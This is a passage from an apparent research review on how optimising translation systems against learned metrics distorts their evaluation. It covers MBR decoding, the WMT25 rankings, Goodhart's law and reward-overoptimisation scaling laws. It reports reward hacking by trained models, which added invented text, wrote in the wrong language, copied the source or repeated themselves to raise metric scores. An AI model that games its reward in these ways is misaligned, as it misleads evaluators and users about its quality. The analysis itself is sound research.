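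MetricX-QE is the clearest case against the safeguard. Raters judged its output worse than that of greedy decoding, yet XCOMET-XXL, XCOMET-XL, MetricX and three versions of CometKiwi all scored it higher. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six unrelated metrics would be, because five belong to the COMET family and the sixth, MetricX, is the reference-based version of the metric used to choose the output.

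COMET-22 and BLEURT scored the MetricX-QE output lower, but their value as a check is limited because translations selected with one also score higher on the other. MBR decoding with COMET-22 raised BLEURT from 77.3 to 78.1, and the raters found no general improvement in that output either.

### From "not yet" to out of stock

In one Chinese text, a customer phones a seller to ask whether an order has shipped. The reply in the next sentence is literally "not yet, can ship in the afternoon". The word for shipping does not appear beside "not yet", so the translator has to work out what has not happened.

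Greedy decoding gave a stiff but accurate translation: "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." MBR decoding with MetricX and with XCOMET-XXL both chose a translation in which the seller does not have the item in stock yet. The table compares these two with a translation chosen by CometKiwi23-XXL, in which the order was not ready yet. Lower MQM and MetricX scores are better.

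| Translation of "not yet" | MQM | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not yet (greedy decoding) | 1 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| not in stock yet | 11 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| not ready yet | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The invented stock problem carried a penalty of ten MQM points for accuracy, but MetricX scored that translation 0.005 better than the one without errors, and XCOMET-XXL scored it 0.002 better. These differences are tiny but large enough to decide which translation is chosen. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET-22 gave the mistranslation clearly lower scores, so using either as a second metric would have exposed this error, but using XCOMET-XXL would not.

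The example also shows that the ratings are noisy. The rater deducted five points for accuracy from another method's translation, "it is not yet ready", but found no error in "it was not ready yet". Averaging over 400 segments reduces this noise but does not remove a rater's consistent habits. Kovacs and colleagues could afford only one rater per translation and say that several would have been better. But because the same person rated all the versions of a segment, differences in strictness between raters did not distort the comparison between methods.

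### Why earlier studies found gains

These results contrast with the human evaluations of 2022 and 2023, in which MBR decoding and some forms of reranking beat the usual output. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the results differ because translation models have changed. Their raters scored Gemini's greedy output above the professional human translations in all six language pairs, whereas the human translations were better in the earlier studies they cite. Perhaps decoding with a metric improved the output of earlier models by removing clumsy wording, which modern language models produce less often. The metric's errors would then outweigh its remaining benefits.

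The error categories allow a partial test. The next table shows average MQM penalties for each type of text under greedy decoding and under MBR decoding with MetricX. "Other" mainly covers style, terminology and local conventions.

| Text | Fluency, greedy | Fluency, MetricX | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, MetricX | Other, greedy | Other, MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 0.38 | 1.33 | 0.65 | 1.63 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
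| English–German user reviews | 0.57 | 0.37 | 2.32 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 2.04 |
| English–German social media | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| English–German speech | 1.21 | 0.48 | 1.77 | 2.44 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Chinese–English news | 0.29 | 0.42 | 3.03 | 3.21 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Chinese–English user reviews | 0.51 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 2.36 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1.38 | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

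Accuracy became worse in six of the seven rows, and the pattern was similar for the other four metrics tested on these texts. Across all five metrics, the accuracy penalty was higher than with greedy decoding in 27 of 35 combinations of metric and text type. The loss of accuracy is therefore well supported, at least for these two language pairs. Fluency changed less consistently. It improved for speech and Chinese reviews, but English–German news became much less fluent as well as less accurate. Each row is based on few segments, so a single row is weak evidence.

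Kovacs and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell partly because MetricX does not read the source, so an invention that many pseudo-references share will score well. This cannot be the whole explanation, because XCOMET-XXL, MetricX-QE and CometKiwi23-XXL all read the source, and each increased accuracy errors in at least five of the seven types of text. Weak pseudo-references do not seem to be the main problem either. From English to German, the rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) between MetricX scores and the raters' scores was only 0.065 when the metric used a human reference, and 0.089 when it used the 128 samples.

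The older evidence also only partly fits the idea that past gains came from fluency. In 2022, MBR decoding with BLEURT reduced mistranslations and omissions as well as awkward phrasing. A simpler explanation is that a better starting translation leaves fewer errors of any kind to remove. That would also fit the lack of a significant gain from German to English in that study.

The results by text type do not support another possible explanation, that the metrics failed because the text was unfamiliar. Learned metrics are trained on little speech or social media, but they did not fail mainly on those texts. Kovacs and colleagues also tested whether a metric whose selections the raters had not judged would have done better, by correlating each metric's scores with the existing ratings. Of the single metrics, only XCOMET-XL looked somewhat more promising. The rated outputs all came from a few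 selection methods, so the test provides little evidence about the rest of the 128 samples.

These results come from one translation model, one sampling method and one pool size. The study makes it unsafe to assume that choosing translations with a single metric improves a strong language model's output, but it does not show that the method always fails. The raters did not judge translations chosen with BLEURT, the metric that had done best in 2022.

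### Metric interference

Decoding is only one place where a metric can influence the translations that it later scores. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for the use of the same or related metrics both to build or steer a system and to evaluate it. Let h(x) be the system's translation of source x, r the human reference and M the metric. An ordinary evaluation computes

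score = M(x, h(x), r)

Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric M′, which is either M or a relative of it:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

Interference is direct when a system uses the metric to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric influenced the model's training, for example through data selection or as the reward in reinforcement learning. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more.

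To measure an indirect case, they trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, four times, each time on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million. One run used randomly selected pairs, and the other three each used the pairs that scored highest on a different QE metric. The three metrics selected largely different pairs. The table gives results for English–Chinese, using the reference-based versions of XCOMET and MetricX. Lower MetricX scores are better.

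| Training data chosen by | BLEU | COMET-22 | COMETKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21.70 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 70.19 | 3.78 |
| COMETKiwi | 26.16 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 74.35 | 2.86 |
| XCOMET | 24.16 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 75.27 | 2.97 |
| MetricX | 23.07 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 74.85 | 2.66 |

Models trained on data selected by any of the three filters scored better on all five metrics than models trained on randomly selected data. BLEU has little in common with the filters, so its higher scores probably reflect a real improvement, although no human raters took part. The scores cannot show which filter is best, because COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX each favoured the model trained on the data it had selected.

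Metric scores diverged more under direct interference, when the same metric guides decoding and scores the output. For English–Chinese, Pombal and colleagues ran MBR decoding with 20 candidates from Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. Using COMET-22 as the utility metric raised COMET-22 from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered BLEURT from 72.89 to 72.55. Using BLEURT instead raised BLEURT to 74.33 and lowered COMET-22 to 87.06. Both choices improved MetricX and XCOMET but lowered BLEU by more than four points. Under a conversion used for ordinary systems, a COMET gain above one point would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that interference probably makes this figure too high.

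The disagreement between COMET-22 and BLEURT was unusual, since the neural metrics all agreed in the other three language pairs tested. That agreement could reflect better translations or errors that the metrics share, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Language models used as judges behaved the same way. On Chinese–English text, the team used two, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, both to choose translations and to score them. Each gave its own choice the highest score. Each also scored the other's choice above greedy decoding, while COMET-22 and chrF scored both choices below it. Two language-model judges can therefore favor the same translation for reasons unrelated to quality, just as two learned metrics can.

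### Distortion in individual translations

An average can hide what happens to each segment, so Pombal and colleagues compared two ways of raising COMET-22 scores on the same text. In one, they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version and used greedy decoding for both, so no metric chose the outputs. In the other, they kept the smaller model and used MBR decoding with COMET-22.

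When the larger model replaced the smaller one, COMET-22 and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. With MBR decoding, they did so for about 63%, and in roughly a third of segments COMET-22 rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET-22 rose by almost two points on average. MBR decoding with BLEURT shifted COMET-22 scores in the same way, though less strongly, which is direct evidence that evaluation is biased when the metric is related to the one used for decoding.

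Because chrF penalises good paraphrases, its disagreement with COMET-22 does not prove that COMET-22 was wrong. The team therefore repeated the comparison with human scores from WMT 2024. They compared GPT-4, which had not used MBR decoding, and a system that had used it with COMET against four other systems. The same distortion appeared between COMET-22 and the human scores. This evidence bears more directly on quality but is less controlled, because GPT-4 and the MBR system differ in much more than decoding.

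### How WMT 2025 ranked systems automatically

Interference can affect public rankings. The 2025 translation competition had 60 systems, too many for human raters to judge in every language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoRank, the automatic ranking that the organisers used to choose which systems the raters would see. For most language pairs, AutoRank combined five scores. Three came from the learned metrics MetricX-24, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL, and two came from the GEMBA-ESA prompt, run once with GPT-4.1 and once with Cohere's Command A.

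AutoRank has four steps:

1. Average each metric's scores over the test set for every system.
2. Subtract the median system's score and divide by the distance between the best system and the 25th percentile. This puts the metrics on a common scale without letting one very bad system compress the differences among the others.
3. Average the scaled scores, with equal weight for every metric.
4. Stretch the result so that the best of N systems gets 1 and the worst gets N.

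The values are therefore not ranks, and a system at 4.4 might be second if a wide gap separates it from the leader.

The organisers published these results in August 2025 as the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, with their warning about reranked systems. Eleven teams had reported using MBR decoding. The organisers hoped that mixing several types of metric would reduce the bias, but they noted that the learned metrics correlate strongly with one another and that some participants had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a training reward.

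Any bias in AutoRank also affected which systems received a human evaluation. For each language pair, the organisers first took the eight highest-ranked systems in the constrained track, which is limited to open models of up to 20 billion parameters. They then added the highest-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18. A system that AutoRank placed too low could miss the human evaluation, and its automatic rank then became its official result. Another 15 language pairs had no human evaluation.

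### How systems moved once people had judged them

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, came first in AutoRank in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. In the human evaluation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, reaching the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs.

The table compares the two in six of them. Shy-hunyuan-MT had an AutoRank of 1.0 in each. The human scores are ESA scores. The rank ranges show the places that the statistical tests do not rule out, and they count the human translation as a competitor where there was one.

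| Language pair | Shy, human score | Shy, human rank | Gemini, AutoRank | Gemini, human score | Gemini, human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 78.7 | 1–4 | 4.4 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| English–Czech | 87.1 | 2 | 3.4 | 88.7 | 1 |
| Czech–German | 87.2 | 4–7 | 2.5 | 90.7 | 1 |
| English–Estonian | 70.3 | 5–6 | 2.5 | 78.8 | 2 |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 5 | 1.8 | 77.6 | 2 |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 8–12 | 2.5 | 85.8 | 2–4 |

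The metrics overstated Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead, but it was still a good system. It was the best constrained entry in ten language pairs, and the raters put it in the top group for Italian and Korean. It also ranked near the top in a second, more careful annotation of 40 English–Serbian documents.

Kocmi and colleagues think the system's training may be the cause. Its developers used reinforcement learning with two rewards, XCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA prompt run with the language model DeepSeek V3. Neither reward was identical to any part of AutoRank, so the developers and the organisers had in effect followed the usual safeguard of evaluating a system with different metrics from those used to train it. But AutoRank included XCOMET-XL, which is a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, and two GEMBA judges that used a prompt similar to the one used in training.

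The English–Czech scores suggest that the learned metrics caused most of the error. All three metrics, including MetricX-24, which was not used as a reward, ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both language-model judges ranked Gemini slightly higher, as the human raters did, but the average of all five scores still put Shy-hunyuan-MT first.

Comparing two versions of the same model isolates the effect of tuning a little better. The organisers collected translations from the ordinary Command A, and a team entered CommandA-WMT, which adds further training, MBR decoding and reasoning to the same model. The table covers the seven language pairs in which raters judged both systems and AutoRank used learned metrics. Lower AutoRank values and higher human scores are better. The human scores are MQM for Korean and ESA for the other pairs.

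| Language pair | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | -4.7 | -4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
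| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

CommandA-WMT had a better AutoRank than the original model in all seven language pairs and a better human score in five. Much of the tuning therefore seems to have helped, although the differences for Italian and Korean are small enough to be chance. The metrics still overstated the gain. For Italian, CommandA-WMT had a better AutoRank than GPT-4.1 (2.6 against 4.5, where lower is better), but the raters scored it lower (75.5 against 79.0). For German, the raters scored the tuned version slightly below the original.

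The Arabic result needs a separate explanation because the raters heavily penalised the many systems that wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in AutoRank, received a human score of 3.2. All three learned metrics rated CommandA-WMT above the original Command A, whose human score was more than twice as high. The main problem is that the metrics miss differences between language varieties. Metric-based tuning may have made this worse by not rewarding the model for keeping to Egyptian Arabic, but the scores do not show whether it did.

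Two other English–Japanese entries moved in opposite directions between AutoRank and the human ranking. In2x, which used MBR decoding, was second in AutoRank, but human raters placed it between ninth and sixteenth. Algharb, which used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, rose from seventh in AutoRank to between second and sixth in the human ranking. It also had the highest human score for English–Chinese, despite an AutoRank of 4.2. Systems that use a metric to choose translations therefore do not always rank lower with human raters than in AutoRank. The rest of the system and the similarity between its metric and the evaluator's probably matter as well.

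The human ranking is also uncertain. The correlation between pairs of annotators was only 0.28 for English–Japanese and 0.23 for English–Chinese, so small differences in rank deserve little weight for those languages. Random disagreement between annotators would not explain why one system led almost every automatic ranking but so few of the human ones.

### Changes at WMT 2026

WMT (2026) announced that it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking for its 2026 competition. It planned to have people judge every submitted system except obviously broken ones and, if there were too many entries, possibly the weakest unconstrained systems. It would distribute the raters' effort by dynamic sampling, so it would no longer use automatic scores to choose which systems they judge. The findings paper, which *Hy-MT3* cites, is subtitled *Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale*. The conference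 meets on 28 and 29 October 2026.

Developers are moving from learned metrics to language-model judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, evaluates the model on the 2026 test set with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores accuracy and fluency without a reference. The stated reason is that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation.

Some competitors now also use language models to choose their output. Wu and colleagues, whose 2026 entry has language models compare candidates in pairs, report a very clear improvement over scoring each candidate separately. They measured this in their own offline tests on the 2025 data, not with WMT's raters. The results with Prometheus 2 and InstructScore suggest that the interference will continue with a different type of metric if language models both choose and evaluate translations.

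## How the gap between score and quality grows with optimisation

Replacing learned metrics with language-model judges changes which errors raise a score, but choosing the highest-scoring candidate still favours both good translations and overrated ones. A simple statistical model predicts how much of the gain in score reflects better translations and under what conditions quality falls.

### The real gain from choosing the best of N

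Suppose a system draws N translations of a source sentence and returns the one that a metric scores highest. This is QE reranking with a single metric, known in other areas of language-model research as best-of-N sampling. Let S be a candidate's score and Q its quality, both in standard deviations from the average candidate for that sentence. If S and Q are jointly normal with correlation r, then

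Q = r · S + √(1 − r²) · Z

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of S. Choosing by S does not favour any value of Z, so Z averages zero among the chosen translations. If e(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the chosen translation has an average score of e(N) and an average quality of r · e(N).

The table shows the result for r = 0.3.

| N | Score gain, e(N) | Quality gain, 0.3 · e(N) | Gap |
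|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

The score overstates the improvement in quality, and the gap widens as the pool of candidate translations grows. Quality still rises, and would fall only if r, the correlation between score and quality, were negative. The gain in score does not depend on r, so a large gain is not evidence that the metric is good.

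The relevant correlation is between metric score and quality among candidates for the same sentence, and it is probably lower than the correlation across a varied test set. The gain also depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. If their quality has a standard deviation of two points on a 100-point scale, a gain of 0.75 standard deviations is only 1.5 points.

The model measures gains relative to an average sample, but systems normally return greedy or beam search output. If the greedy translation is one standard deviation better than the average sample, choosing the best of 100 samples with r = 0.3 gives a worse result than greedy decoding. This could explain some of the losses that Kovacs and colleagues' raters found, even if quality never fell as the pool grew.

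### Goodhart's law and the errors that make quality fall

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

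The regressional form is the one in the table. The metric equals quality plus independent noise, so a high score usually reflects both good quality and lucky noise. For normal noise, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected result as

quality gain = score gain · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise has ten times the variance of quality, r is about 0.3 and only one-eleventh of the gain in score is a gain in quality. This share is smaller than the 30% in the table because this formula measures score and quality in the same units, and the noise widens the spread of the scores.

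If the amount of noise is known, shrinking the score corrects the forecast of quality, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as apparently the easiest to overcome. But shrinking every candidate's score by the same proportion doesn't change their ranking, so the system still returns the same translation.

In the extremal form, selection reaches outputs for which the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds, such as translations in the wrong language. As an invented example, suppose one sample in 1,000 is in the wrong language, its quality is five standard deviations below average, and the metric scores it above every other candidate. All other samples follow the normal model with r = 0.3.

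| N | Chance of a wrong-language sample in the pool | Quality gain without the fault | Quality gain with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.97 | -2.80 |

Quality now rises until there are around 20 to 30 candidates, then falls. An ordinary check of the metric would hardly reveal the problem, because if the wrong-language samples score five standard deviations above average, they lower the correlation over all samples only from 0.30 to about 0.27.

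Quality can also fall from its peak when errors are independent of quality but occasionally very large. As the pool grows, the highest score is increasingly likely to come from a huge error on an average translation, so the quality gain shrinks back towards zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. Quality ends up below that of an average sample only if large overestimates occur mainly on bad translations, as in the wrong-language example.

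*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a metric that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so inaccurate scores do not by themselves cause a decline in quality.

Causal and adversarial effects require more than selection. A causal effect occurs when someone intervenes in the process that connects the measure to the goal, like a teacher who changes students' test scores. An adversarial effect occurs when other people exploit the measure for their own aims. Entrants who tune a system to the metrics that will rank it come close to this, although they presumably also want good translations.

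### Measuring distance from the original model

The number of candidates measures the strength of selection but not of training. For a common scale, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's distribution p and the distribution q after selection or training:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log(q(y) / p(y)), summed over all outputs y

The KL divergence of q from p is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when q often produces outputs that are rare under p. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

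For best-of-N sampling, the divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the share of the model's samples that score below a given output. For a single random sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of N samples falls below u only if all N do, which has probability uᴺ, so its density is N · uᴺ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this density is log N + (N − 1) · E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/N for the highest of N samples. This gives

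KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The value is 1.40 nats for 10 candidates, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000.

The derivation assumes that no two samples have the same score. A model that often repeats a sentence breaks this assumption, and the formula then gives only an upper bound on the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the exact divergence levels off while the formula keeps growing. For instance, if the highest-scoring translation has a probability of one half, the divergence cannot exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), however many samples are drawn.

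For large N, e(N) is roughly √(2 · log N). Under the normal model, score and quality therefore both rise roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Measuring the true curve would require human ratings at many levels of optimisation. In 2022 Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by letting a large model stand in for the human raters. Their subject was a language model that follows general instructions, not a translation system, and the experiment ran as follows:

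1. Take a reward model, a network that scores answers, with 6 billion parameters. Treat its scores as the truth, or gold score.
2. Have it label 100,000 pairs of answers by which one is better.
3. Train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They serve as proxies.
4. Optimise a language model's answers for a proxy, by best-of-N sampling or by reinforcement learning, and track the gold score.

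With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the change in gold score from the original model, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-N sampling: R = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the early gain steeper, and a larger β makes the later decline stronger. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If β were zero, the gold score would rise in a straight line with d, as in the normal model. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal errors. They interpret the difference between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score as regressional error.

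"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-N formula using data from at most 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger support than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined less. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so a stronger generator did not make the proxy safer to optimise.

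The gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, so they may have made the same errors, which the experiment could not detect. A gold model can also be wrong about what people prefer. The curves show how a proxy diverges from the model that labelled its data, which is only part of the gap between a translation metric's scores and readers' judgements.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that the decline is possible but not inevitable. They prove that, under common conditions, the expected true reward in best-of-N sampling rises throughout as N grows, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once, from rising to falling or the reverse.

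One experiment used 60,000 answers generated for a single prompt and a proxy deliberately made wrong only at the top of its range, where higher proxy scores meant lower true ones. With errors in the top 5% of answers, plain best-of-N sampling did clearly worse than a softer rule by around 50 candidates. This is unsurprising, since 50 random draws include at least one answer from the top 5% in 92% of cases.

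They also trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 labelled pairs and applied them to 12,600 answers per prompt. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell. Where the proxy and gold scores always conflicted, the best choice was not to select at all. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports a rise and fall for standard best-of-N sampling.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine how the peak depends on the amount of human preference data. Their theory treats optimisation as a choice among normally distributed rewards, and bounds the gain by

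gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of the true reward and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the bound because the data contain too little information to identify better responses. The logarithm grows so slowly that doubling the greatest possible gain under this bound would require increasing pM from 1,000 to roughly eight trillion.

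To test the prediction, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which logarithmic form was better, but √(log M) fit the larger proxies better. The pattern held when the labels were noisy and about a third of them differed from the noise-free ones.

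These results again come from general prompts, with a model in place of human judges. The bound depends on p, which nobody has measured for translation, so it cannot give a safe pool size. It does suggest that collecting more ratings of the same kind will raise the useful limit on pool size only slowly.

### Training on outputs that a metric has chosen

Selecting among candidates adds computation to every translation. A system can instead do the selection once, to create training data, and then return to beam search or greedy decoding. *MBR and QE Finetuning* (2023) does this with source sentences that have no human translation. Candidates come from either the model itself or a stronger teacher model, and MBR decoding or QE reranking picks the training examples. Both methods improved models already fine-tuned on human translations. With a large language model as the teacher, they also beat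 fine-tuning on human translations.

The trained model then tends to produce the kind of output the metric scored highly, including any errors the metric did not penalise. This is indirect metric interference, which is easy to miss because the system no longer uses a metric when translating.

Preference optimisation also uses rejected candidates. A metric ranks two translations of the same source, and training makes the higher-ranked one more probable relative to the other. Direct alignment methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) do this without a separate reward model during training, but the translation model can still learn the metric's errors from wrongly ranked pairs.

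Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted preference optimisation, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Penalising length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The study measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and did not test translation, so it is evidence of a general risk but not of any particular limit on optimisation with metric-ranked translation pairs.

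### Reinforcement learning with a metric as the reward

*RIVAL* (2025) recounts that early work on reinforcement learning for translation used BLEU as the reward, partly because ordinary training cannot optimise BLEU directly. A QE metric needs no human references, so training can use any text in the source language.

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a method close to repeated QE reranking. For each source sentence, the model generated eight translations and trained on the one a QE metric scored highest. The process ran for 10 or 20 rounds with a 7-billion-parameter language model and a smaller dedicated translation model.

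When models were trained with one version of COMET-QE as the reward, the reward rose but BLEURT fell in three of the four combinations of model and language group. BLEURT rose before falling in two of these and fell from the start in the third. The metric's scores for a Chinese–English example help explain why. The correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. Adding an invented list of drinking rules raised the score to 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English scored 4.58. Translations of the wrong length or in the wrong language were rare early in training but increased sharply later.

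He and colleagues then excluded any candidate that had an implausible length or was in the wrong language. The table shows the smaller translation model's average results for English–Ukrainian and Czech–Ukrainian in both directions.

| Training | COMET-22 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback training | 71.2 | 59.4 |
| COMET-QE as the reward | 73.6 | 41.4 |
| COMET-QE with faulty candidates excluded | 79.3 | 65.9 |

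COMET-22 rose even when BLEURT fell by 18 points. Inspection of the outputs showed severe wrong-language errors, so BLEURT was the better measure of quality in this case.

Professional translators compared the 7-billion-parameter model's output before and after training with the exclusions. They judged the trained model's output better or equal in 92.5% of English–Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese–English cases. This supports the claim that QE rewards can improve translation, but the percentages include ties, so they do not show how often training improved the output. The translators did not judge the model trained without the exclusions, so the evidence for its decline comes from BLEURT and the researchers' own inspection.

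Later studies found similar failures with newer models. Many of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes an output more probable if its reward is above the average for a group of outputs from the same source, and less probable if it is below. *MO-GRPO* (2025) trained models to translate into Chinese using two rewards at once. With ordinary GRPO, 68.7% of the outputs in one setting were not in Chinese, compared with 1.2% in another. According to a GPT-based judge, a Qwen model improved but a Llama model was clearly over-optimised.

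*Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes training with the same two rewards as Shy-hunyuan-MT, the system that led WMT's automatic ranking in 2025. The models tended to repeat themselves late in training, which could make training collapse, so the developers penalised repetition.

Liu and colleagues found that models trained on QE metrics alone learned to copy the source, so they had to make several additions to the reward. They first added a word-alignment score, which checks that each source word has a counterpart in the translation and vice versa. This penalises missing and invented content, but a translation in the wrong language can still align well, and copied words align especially well. They therefore gave any output in the wrong language the minimum reward. Their language identifier often missed text that mixed languages, so they added another program to find and mask the foreign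 passages.

They also trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with this combined reward in two ways, once on the best of 32 candidates for each sentence and once with GRPO. The table gives averages over translation directions into and out of seven languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words, and MetricX scores are better the closer they are to zero. Outputs in the wrong language get the minimum score on the learned metrics.

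| Training | spBLEU | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.27 | 64.97 | -7.42 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 32 | 18.82 | 67.27 | -6.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.49 | 71.34 | -5.40 |

Reinforcement learning had the best result on every metric, and Gemini 3 Flash, a language model used as a judge, scored it at 67.0, against 57.3 for the original model. But fine-tuning achieved 70% of reinforcement learning's total gain on spBLEU and only 36% of its gain on MetricX, the metric in the reward. Reinforcement learning's extra gain over fine-tuning was therefore a larger share of the total on the metric it optimised. This would be consistent with a growing gap between score and quality, but it does not prove one, because spBLEU may also miss real improvements.

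### Why training can go further than selection

MBR decoding and reranking with a QE metric can select an output only if it is among the N samples, so neither can make an output more than N times as probable as it is under the model. If the model produces a certain kind of faulty output once in a million samples, that fault will appear in a pool of 1,000 samples for only about one in 1,000 source sentences, no matter how highly the metric scores it.

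Training removes this limit because each round starts from the model produced by the last. Suppose 0.1% of a model's samples share a fault that always earns the highest score. If the model trains on the best of eight samples and learns to reproduce the chosen outputs exactly, the faulty share rises to 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Four rounds have the same effect as choosing the best of 4,096 samples (8⁴), although each round generates only eight per sentence. Real training reproduces the chosen outputs less exactly, but the calculation fits the sudden late surge that He and colleagues saw.

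Training may also favour different metric errors than selection does. If a metric overrates one translation by chance, that error can decide which candidate is selected for that sentence, but training on it teaches a model little that applies to other sentences. An error such as rewarding extra text recurs across sentences, so training can teach the model to add text regularly. This distinction is plausible, but the translation studies did not test it separately.

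Reinforcement learning does not necessarily do more harm than best-of-N sampling for a given score. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it moved much further from the original model before reaching its best gold score. At the same proxy score, reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but eventually reached a higher gold peak. KL divergence is therefore useful for tracking one method but a poor way to compare the risks of different methods. Penalising KL divergence during training had much the same effect as stopping earlier, although this may depend on the training settings.

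A developer can undo the effects of selecting translations with a metric by changing the decoding method, but a fault learned in training stays in the model and affects greedy decoding and every new pool of candidates. If the fault becomes common enough, MBR decoding no longer filters it out.

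## Ways to reduce metric bias

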